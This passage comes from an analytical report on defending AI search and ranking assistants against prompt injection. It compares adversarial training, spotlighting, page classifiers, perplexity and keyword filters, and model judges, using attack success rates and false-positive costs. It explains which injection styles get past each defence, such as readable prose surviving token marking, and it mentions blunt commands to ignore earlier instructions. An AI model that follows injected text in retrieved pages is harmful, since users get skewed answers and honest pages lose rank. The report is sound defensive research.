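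This defence worked best against token noise. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of beam search aimed directly at the model fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to 0% on Gemini 2.5, while that of tree search, which produces readable injections, fell only to 94.6%. In an email scenario, beam search fell from 74.8% to 4.2% and tree search from 99.8% to 53.6%. Readable injections may have lost more of their effect in the email scenario because the training data included the email function but not the calendar one.

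If protection weakens when a model uses a different tool, it may weaken further when the model is ranking products instead of calling tools. A model that has learned not to send passport numbers to strangers might still rank a kettle first because a web page contains an instruction to do so. Such training also would not help against planted claims that contain no instruction, like the BBC journalist's article.

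Combining defences helped. When Shi and colleagues ended Gemini 2.5's prompt with a warning not to reveal private information, tree search's success rate in the calendar scenario dropped from 94.6% to 6.2%. But that warning describes the exact harm in the test. A search company would need a warning about favouring products that still left the assistant free to recommend something.

### Marking untrusted text

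An operator can also mark text that comes from outside. Shi and colleagues tested a version called spotlighting, in which the program inserts special tokens throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions that appear between them.

The inserted tokens break up the exact sequence a token search chose, which probably explains why the success rate of fixed noise fell from 98.6% to 13.0%. Readable text keeps its meaning when interrupted, and tree search's injections still worked 75.2% of the time. But the success rate of a third method, which also writes ordinary prose, fell from 96.8% to 18.0%.

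Marking can show a search assistant where a sentence came from, but not whether to believe it. The assistant has to use the claims on a tablet maker's page to answer a question about tablets, so it can ignore an instruction to list the maker's tablet first and still be swayed by a claim that the tablet is the clear favourite of students.

### Classifiers on retrieved pages

A classifier separately checks whether a page contains an injection. In Shi and colleagues' version, a second model processes the retrieved text and the assistant's response to check whether the response follows instructions from that text. This classifier stopped nearly all the fixed noise, but the best fixed readable injection got through 37.6% of the time.

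Perplexity has tested classifiers that read only the page. Its researchers built 38,675 pairs of web pages for *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most of them based on injections that a browser agent had encountered on live sites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each pair is a page with an injection and a copy without it, so a classifier can't succeed just by learning which topics attract attackers.

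Large models differed in how they balanced catching injections against wrongly flagging clean pages. When they read these pages as HTML, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3% of the clean copies and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4.0%. Their overall accuracy implies that Astra caught about 97% of the injections and Opus 5.5 about 80%. A small classifier that the researchers trained caught about 98% and flagged only 1.4% of the clean copies, but it had the advantage of training on other pages from the same collection, while the large models had only a written prompt.

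The collection may also leave out fluent optimised injections, which matter most here. It began with pages that Perplexity's existing classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had picked out, and three language models then voted on whether each page contained an injection. Any injection that both the classifier and the patterns missed would not be in the benchmark. High catch rates on injections found in the wild therefore don't show how well a classifier would recognise text from RAF or tree search.

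The models also caught fewer injections when they read pages as Markdown instead of HTML. The catch rate fell by roughly 14 to 16 percentage points for injections meant to override the user's preferences, but by only about 4 points for blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. An injection that promotes a product is more like a preference override than a blunt command.

A separate check is useful even if the assistant's own model can recognise injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model flagged the page when the researchers asked it only to look for injections.

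Promotional text without a command needs a different classifier. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score product listings for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. The system moves a flagged listing to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason. Yu, Zeng and colleagues tested it on readable texts made with CORE, the method that Jin and colleagues used to promote Amazon products. The system caught 89.6% of the texts that argued for a product and 96.2% of the fake reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts.

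The attacker adapted these attacks to the ranking model, GPT-4o-mini, but not to the defence, which the attacker never saw. Answer engines read both product listings and web pages, but the attacks were much easier to catch among Amazon listings than among web passages, where the defence found only half of the arguments and 77% of the fake reviews.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns too low a probability, which should catch token noise but not readable prose. In Nimase and colleagues' ranking experiments, GCG suffixes raised the perplexity of product descriptions to about nine times that of the originals, while text from tree search lowered it slightly.

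Surprisingly, the filter around Gemini barely affected beam search. Shi and colleagues had set it to flag 1% of harmless texts, and the best fixed injection still succeeded 97.8% of the time. This is possibly because beam search chooses fairly probable tokens, so its suffixes may look less strange than GCG's.

Averaging can also hide a short burst of noise. Suppose a description has 200 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of noise with a perplexity of 2,000. Perplexity averages the logarithms, so for the whole text it is

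exp((200 × ln 20 + 20 × ln 2,000) / 220) ≈ 30,

which is hardly suspicious. Yu and colleagues instead divide the text into windows of ten tokens and use the worst one. In this example, that window would score around 2,000. The right threshold depends on the kind of text, however, and they found that one set on one type of page can fail on another.

### How much ranking gain survives a filter

Nimase and colleagues measured how much of each method's ranking gain remained after filtering, because detection rates don't show whether the injections that get past a filter are the ones that work. When a filter flagged an edited description, they restored the original, so the edit produced no gain.

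The researchers compared a keyword filter with a model judge. The keyword filter looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" or "top choice". The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, estimates the probability that a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. The keyword filter flagged about 6% of the original descriptions, so they set the judge's threshold to flag 6% as well. The last column of the table shows results for the two filters combined, with a 10% limit on false positives. All the gains are normalised rank gains on Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means a rise from last place to first.

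| Method | Edits flagged by the judge | Gain before filtering | Gain after the judge | Gain after the keyword filter | Gain after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix (30 targets only) | 100% | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| RAF | 55% | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| StealthRank | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Single-attempt suffix | 15% | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
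| Tree search, written by Llama | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, written by Qwen | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Six strongest rewriting styles | 10% to 76% | 0.079 to 0.125 | 0.020 to 0.108 | 0.015 to 0.071 | 0.007 to 0.046 |

The judge removed all of the small gains that the token-gradient methods had made. It caught barely half of RAF's texts, but those included the ones that had moved a product up.

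The judge's catch rate varied widely by rewriting style. It caught about three quarters of the descriptions with added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those in a more authoritative tone, which kept nearly all their gain. The judge and the keyword filter also caught different rewrites. The style that combined all the others kept 0.108 of its 0.125 gain after the judge but only 0.015 after the keyword filter, because it used so many of the listed words.

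Filtering can also remove most of the benefit of optimising on an open model. Before filtering, tree search by Llama gained about 0.13 more than a suffix Llama wrote in one attempt. After filtering by the judge, the difference fell to about 0.03, presumably because the search had pushed the text towards more obvious promotion. Much more of the gain survived when Qwen wrote the suffixes, even though the judge was also a Qwen model. Which model writes the suffix can therefore matter more after filtering than before it.

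No attacker tuned text against the judge or the keyword list, so these results are for fixed attacks. They also come from the model the search was run on. Nimase and colleagues don't report gains after filtering for the closed GPT-4o-mini.

### The cost to honest pages

A 6% false-positive rate is expensive for a search engine. In an index of one million honest pages, the filter would flag

0.06 × 1,000,000 = 60,000

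of them. Suppose that another 1,000 pages contained injections and the filter caught 60% of those. It would flag 600 injected pages along with the 60,000 honest ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The Common Crawl survey described earlier confirmed injections on only about 8 pages in a million, although it could recognise only familiar wording.

Users would also notice the false alarms. If an assistant reads ten honest pages for an answer and each has a 6% chance of being flagged, the chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. The figure would probably be lower for some topics and higher for others, because false alarms cluster. The keyword filter flagged 20% of the original texts in a mixed set of books, news, debate and web pages. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold at 5% on four of their datasets and applied it to the fifth, the judge flagged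 43% of the honest descriptions in one small set of product catalogues.

A company can reduce the harm to wrongly flagged pages by checking them again or ranking them lower instead of removing them. Rewriting every page avoids the need to flag any, but it can also lower the ranking of honest pages. In a smaller test by Yu and colleagues, paraphrasing or shortening all the listings pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for their classifier.

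### Developers' own figures

Recent figures from AI companies mostly describe agents, and many come from tests that give the attacker several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% against Muse Spark. With a single attempt, which is closer to what a fixed web page allows, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

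The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successful attacks about 5% of the time. Anthropic's system card reports the largest improvements in coding, computer use and browser use, none of which is the same as ranking products in an answer.

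Some of a product's protection comes from safeguards outside the model. In a test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. The success rate was 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards.

eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes how OpenAI hardened its browser agent, Atlas, with an adaptive test in which an automated attacker learns by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material that an agent processes. This doesn't contradict the 20.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the tests differ and the 20.0% allows 15 attempts, while the 3.77% is an average. OpenAI calls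 GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol, but the comparison doesn't include a failure rate for either model.

Perplexity's study allows the clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks on recent models. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks with injections copied from live pages. An attacker then revised each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total.

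| Target | Original injection | Adapted injection | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change files or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original injections are fixed, but nobody is known to have optimised them on an open model, so their low success rates are a baseline for stock text found on the web. The adapted injections are query-based attacks. Chen and colleagues at Perplexity did not measure transfer, because they did not try an injection adapted to one agent on the others. They found that 28% of the tasks were vulnerable on all seven agents, but they used text tuned to each agent.

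Of these developers' results, only the 18% for Gemini 2.5 measures optimised injections transferred from another model. None of the tests measures product rankings or checks whether a search would find the page, and Shi and colleagues state that they always assumed it had been retrieved. The closest to a test of rankings is Perplexity's set of attacks on an agent's answer, which succeeded against every agent more often than attacks on files or settings did.
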